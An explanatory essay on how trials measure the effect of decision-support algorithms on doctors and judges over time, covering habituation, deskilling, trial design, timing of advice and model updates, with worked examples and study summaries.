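Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and an algorithm diagnoses 80 correctly. They agree on 70 patients, including 60 whom both get right. They disagree on the other 30, where the algorithm is right about 20 and the doctor about 10. The algorithm can change the doctor's accuracy only through these 30 patients:

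correct diagnoses = 70 + times the doctor rightly follows the algorithm − times the doctor wrongly follows it

If the doctor follows the algorithm in a random quarter of the disagreements, accuracy is 70 + 5 − 2.5, or 72.5%. If experience later leads the doctor to follow it in three-quarters of them, accuracy rises to 70 + 15 − 7.5, or 77.5%. A trial that covered only the early period would measure a third of the later gain. If the doctor instead started at three-quarters and gradually fell to a quarter, much as judges in Kentucky returned to their old habits, the same trial would measure three times the lasting gain.

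Accuracy also depends on which disagreements lead the doctor to follow the algorithm. If the doctor follows it 12 times and it is right in only four of them, accuracy falls to 70 + 4 − 8, or 66%, which is worse than the doctor would do without it. This could happen if the algorithm's mistakes look plausible and its best predictions look odd. A doctor who always chose correctly would reach 90%, better than the doctor or the algorithm alone. If the doctor follows the algorithm in a quarter of disagreements, accuracy can be anywhere from 62.5% to 77.5%. A hospital therefore needs to record separately how often doctors follow the algorithm when it is right and when it is wrong.

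### First use and long use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial could measure at any time. The next table gives invented results for four groups of doctors in the twelfth month of a trial.

| Doctors' experience of the algorithm | Accuracy in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 72% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 74% |
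| Have had it since month 1 | 78% |
| Had it for 11 months, then lost it | 69% |

The immediate effect is the gain from first use, here two points. The habituation effect is the extra gain from long use, here four points. They add up to the global effect, the six-point difference between always having the algorithm and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the algorithm and those who never had it. Here it is minus three points, so the doctors have become worse at working alone.

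If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, doctors need practice before they use the algorithm on real patients. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, doctors may have started to accept everything the algorithm recommends, or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing doctors to find out which happened. The two rates described above would also help, because blind acceptance raises the rate of following wrong predictions, while ignoring the algorithm lowers the rate of following right ones.

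Few trials can separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. In one common design, researchers decide at random, for each case, whether the evaluator sees the algorithm's output. Each evaluator then gets less experience with the algorithm than under full adoption, and that experience may also affect their decisions in the cases where they don't see its output.

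Suppose that seeing the algorithm on every case would eventually teach doctors to agree with it 20 percentage points more often when it is right, and 20 points less often when it is wrong. That would make them 20 points more accurate. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors in a trial that shows them the algorithm on half of their cases learn half as much, so a long trial would underestimate the effect of full adoption by 10 points. If the algorithm is fairly accurate but its errors make doctors gradually ignore it, the trial will overestimate the effect instead.

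Their alternative is to randomise the doctors. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, some start at different times and others stop at different times. In any month, the trial includes all four groups in the table. The drawback is that it needs many doctors. In simulations where doctors relied increasingly on the algorithm, this design needed at least about 175 doctors to estimate the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when the change was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Doctors also talk to one another, so a trial might have to assign whole clinics rather than individuals.

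### How the trial itself changes behaviour

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways a trial's design could affect how readily judges follow an algorithm. Judges may follow it more if they see its scores more often, because they prefer to handle all their cases the same way. They may follow it less if it produces more "high risk" predictions than they have the capacity to act on, or if they see it make more errors, though to see errors they must find out how the cases turned out.

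The first of these can be written as:

chance of following the algorithm = b + a × share of earlier cases with a score

Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, and the algorithm recommends money bail for 20 more defendants per 100 than the judges would on their own. In a trial where two judges each see scores for a random half of their cases, they follow the algorithm in 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%, of disagreements, so the scores lead to 10 more bail orders per 100 scored cases. Now suppose a second trial has the same algorithm, the same defendants and judges who think the same way, but one judge always sees the scores and the other never does. The first judge follows the algorithm in 70% of disagreements, so the scores lead to 14 more bail orders per 100 scored cases.

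A capacity limit can reverse the error. Suppose that the chance of following the algorithm is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of earlier cases with a visible "high risk" prediction, and that half of all predictions are "high risk". In a trial where judges see scores for half of their cases, they follow the algorithm 40% of the time, producing eight extra bail orders per 100. With scores on every case, they follow it 30% of the time, producing six. The trial would then overstate the effect of full adoption. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, makes the related point that people might rely less on a tool if its rate of false alarms rose after the trial.

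Raji and Liu applied their models to data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They simulated several judges and varied how the scored cases were divided among them. This changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges followed rules that Raji and Liu chose, so the results show how large the distortion could be, but not whether real judges behave this way.

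The researchers who ran the Dane County trial tested whether seeing a score in one case affected decisions in others, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reordered the cases. A judge who responds to the overall share of cases with scores would behave much the same in any order, so the test could easily have missed the effect.

### Scarce advice

An experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found that people who got an algorithm's advice less often gave it more weight, the opposite of what the exposure model predicts. Online, 1,096 participants estimated the risk that each of 50 real defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested before trial. They made a first prediction and then, depending on their group, saw the algorithm's estimate for all, some or none of the defendants. The finding comes from participants who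 got advice at random times, among whom the correlation between how often they got advice and how much weight they gave it was −0.29.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program never showed advice that matched a participant's first prediction. People who already thought like the algorithm therefore got less advice, and they may also have been more willing to accept it. The experiment also lasted only about 20 minutes, and a preference for handling all cases alike might take longer to form. That preference might also be stronger in a judge who has to defend decisions in public.

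Noti and Chen mainly wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn when to give advice. They used 6,250 predictions by other people to train a second model to recognise when the risk algorithm was probably closer to the truth than the person. It was right 74% of the time. The table compares the groups' scores, where 1 means perfect predictions and larger squared errors give lower scores.

| When people saw advice | Average weight on advice | Score of final predictions | First predictions at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
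|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| Always | 0.32 | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| At random times | 0.77 | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.81 | 0.781 | 62.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.79 | 0.825 | 60.6% |

The last group's advice depended on knowing the true outcomes, so its results show the most that better timing could achieve. The people whose advice came from the trained model did slightly better than those who always got advice. They wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk (23% against 38%) but missed more of those who went on to break their release terms (51% against 42%). They may have given the advice so much weight partly because it came with a message that their own prediction was probably wrong.

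### When evaluators start to think like the algorithm

The table's last column covers the predictions participants made about each defendant before seeing any advice, so the differences between groups must come from what they had learned on earlier cases. Participants never found out what the defendants had done, so they could learn only from the algorithm, and their initial predictions became only slightly more accurate.

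Some of what they learned was to imitate the algorithm, which never gave anyone a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate gave a first prediction of zero only 2.2% of the time, compared with 11% for those who received selective advice. Constant advice had therefore led them to drop a good habit.

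If people imitate the algorithm, early results are a poor guide to later ones, because the gain from combining two judgments depends on the two being wrong in different cases. In the example of 100 patients, the doctor is right about 10 patients whom the algorithm gets wrong. If the doctor gradually adopts the algorithm's way of judging, those 10 correct diagnoses may disappear before anyone notices, because the doctor will also agree with the algorithm more often.

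Evaluators may also lose skills they no longer practise. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, summarised by HMP Global Learning Network) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they had started working with it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is consistent with a negative skilling effect, but the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

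A field study in Kenya suggests the opposite. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a program based on GPT-4o that checks their notes during the visit and shows a red alert for serious problems. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

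Over the study, the share of visits in which the program's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians and stayed roughly steady among the others. They seem to have learned to avoid problems before the program flagged them. But unrecorded vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than diagnosis. The study didn't test how the clinicians would perform if the program were taken away.

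The program's effect also grew after an initial period, so early results would have understated it. Learning was only part of the reason, because Penda was still adjusting the program during that period and afterwards actively encouraged clinicians to use it. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, had reached only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

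### Accuracy now or learning later

An algorithm's designer may have to choose between helping evaluators today and teaching them something useful for later. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor should use to predict a patient's risk. The doctor interprets the results and may misjudge how much each test matters.

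In their example, the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The expected squared error of the doctor's prediction is the sum of:

(believed weight − true weight)² for each test the doctor uses

(true weight)² for each test the doctor does not use

With all three tests, the error is 0.25 + 0 + 0.0025, or 0.2525. With no tests, it is 0.14. The best choice for a single patient is to leave out the first test, even though it is the most informative, because the doctor overrates it so much. The error is then 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025, or 0.0925.

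But a doctor who never uses the first test never learns how much weight to give it. If one use is enough to learn a test's true weight, a doctor who uses all three tests makes no errors after the first patient, while a doctor who uses only the other two keeps an error of 0.09 on every patient. Leaving out the first test still gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525), but a higher one over three (0.2725 against 0.2525).

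The benefit takes longer to appear when the doctor learns more slowly. If the doctor corrects only a tenth of the remaining misjudgment after each patient, using all three tests gives better predictions from the sixth patient onwards, but these gains don't make up for the early losses until the 14th. A trial that added up the errors on the first ten patients would make the choice that is worse in the long run look better.

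Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm given the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and the speed of learning can always achieve the best possible result by recommending the same set of tests throughout. Starting with familiar tests and switching later has no advantage, because it only postpones the learning. The more weight the designer gives to future patients, or the faster doctors learn, the more informative the best set becomes. These results assume that doctors eventually learn the truth about any test they keep using, which may not happen if they see outcomes for only some patients.

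### When a new version arrives

Even a long, careful trial describes only the version of the model that people used. Developers replace models to improve them, or because patients, equipment or record systems have changed since training. The evaluator's experience is then with the old model, although the new one may look the same on screen.

Suppose a program has been right for 180 of a doctor's last 200 patients, or 90%, and its replacement is right for 30 of the next 40, or 75%. A doctor who treats the two as the same program will estimate its accuracy at 210/240, or 87.5%. One who gives the old record the weight of only ten cases will estimate 39/50, or 78%, which is much closer to the new program's 75%. The long experience that made the first doctor's opinion of the old program reliable slows learning about the new one.

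An update that makes a program more accurate can also make its users' decisions less accurate, if the new version makes mistakes in cases where they have learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

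They tested the idea with an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as errors on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time.

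Suppose the old Marvin is wrong about exactly the 20 blue squares among 100 objects. A player who has learned this accepts the other 80 judgments and earns $3.20. If the new version is wrong about only 15 of the blue squares, a player who changes nothing still earns $3.20, and can earn more by learning which five it now judges correctly. If its 15 mistakes all fall among the other objects, the same player earns 4 cents on each of 65 correct judgments and loses 16 cents on each of the 15 wrong ones, for a total of 20 cents. A player who knew nothing about Marvin's mistakes and accepted every judgment would earn $1.

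Players performed better after an update that introduced no new kinds of error. After an equally accurate update that did introduce them, players did worse than those who had kept the old version. Feedback after every round helped them learn the new pattern and recover. A doctor who rarely learns whether a prediction was right would take longer to adjust.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. They trained models on 200 examples, then on 5,000, and counted how many of the first model's correct answers the second also got right. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, the share was only 40%, although the second model was clearly better overall. Developers can raise the share by penalising new errors during training. Small increases in the share reduce accuracy only slightly, but avoiding nearly all new errors can reduce it considerably.

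Users often can't tell what a model update has changed, a problem that Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls update opacity. A doctor may enter the same facts for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may be wrong, since retraining can make a model worse for some patients. Two hospitals that retrain their own copies of one program can also get conflicting diagnoses. Hatherley discusses explanations that compare the old and new versions, regular reports on each update, and training that limits new errors, but finds significant limits or risks in each.

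People may not notice that an update has made a model worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting the model after such an update. It also cites work in which simply announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. An announcement gives the doctor in the example above a reason to discount the old record, but it does not show where the new errors are.

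An organisation also should not expect its decisions to gain the full benefit of a better model. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. They always fell short of the best performance possible with the aid, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest.

### What speeds up useful learning

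One simple aid is to show evaluators their own accuracy next to the algorithm's. The Sydney researchers whose students judged moving dots tried this in a later experiment with 65 students, who could request a recommendation that was right 70% of the time. After each of six blocks, the students saw how accurate they and the algorithm had been on easy and hard images. Half also read that they could get 70% of the hard images right by requesting the recommendation for each one.

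Even so, students with this hint requested the recommendation for only 56% of hard images, while students without it did so for 47%. The two groups got 65% and 63% of the hard images right, and both differences could be due to chance. Requests on hard images increased over the six blocks, so the students were still learning. All the students saw the comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. It does show that people can know an algorithm is better on certain cases and still not use it on all of them. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm.

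Practice with feedback had a clearer effect. In an experiment with 162 students, the same researchers gave some of them a practice round of hard images and told them after each one whether they were right. These students averaged 53% in that round, barely better than guessing. In the main task, they requested help on 40% of hard images, compared with 30% among students who had practised only on easy ones. The extra practice did not make them noticeably better at seeing the dots move, but it seems to have taught them how badly they needed help, which an overconfident evaluator has to learn. Students got 67% of hard images right with a recommendation, compared with 59% when they decided alone.

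Asking evaluators for their own judgment first can also improve decisions, but they still sometimes give up good judgments. In one such experiment, which Noti and Chen cite, the person's first answer was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's answer made the person's answer worse.

Asking evaluators for their own judgment before showing them the algorithm's advice also does not keep their judgment independent over time. The participants who learned to avoid predicting a risk of zero had given their own answer before every piece of advice. If a hospital compares doctors' first judgments with the algorithm's after a year, it may therefore find close agreement because the doctors have come to imitate the algorithm. To find out how they would judge without it, the hospital would need some doctors who have never used it.
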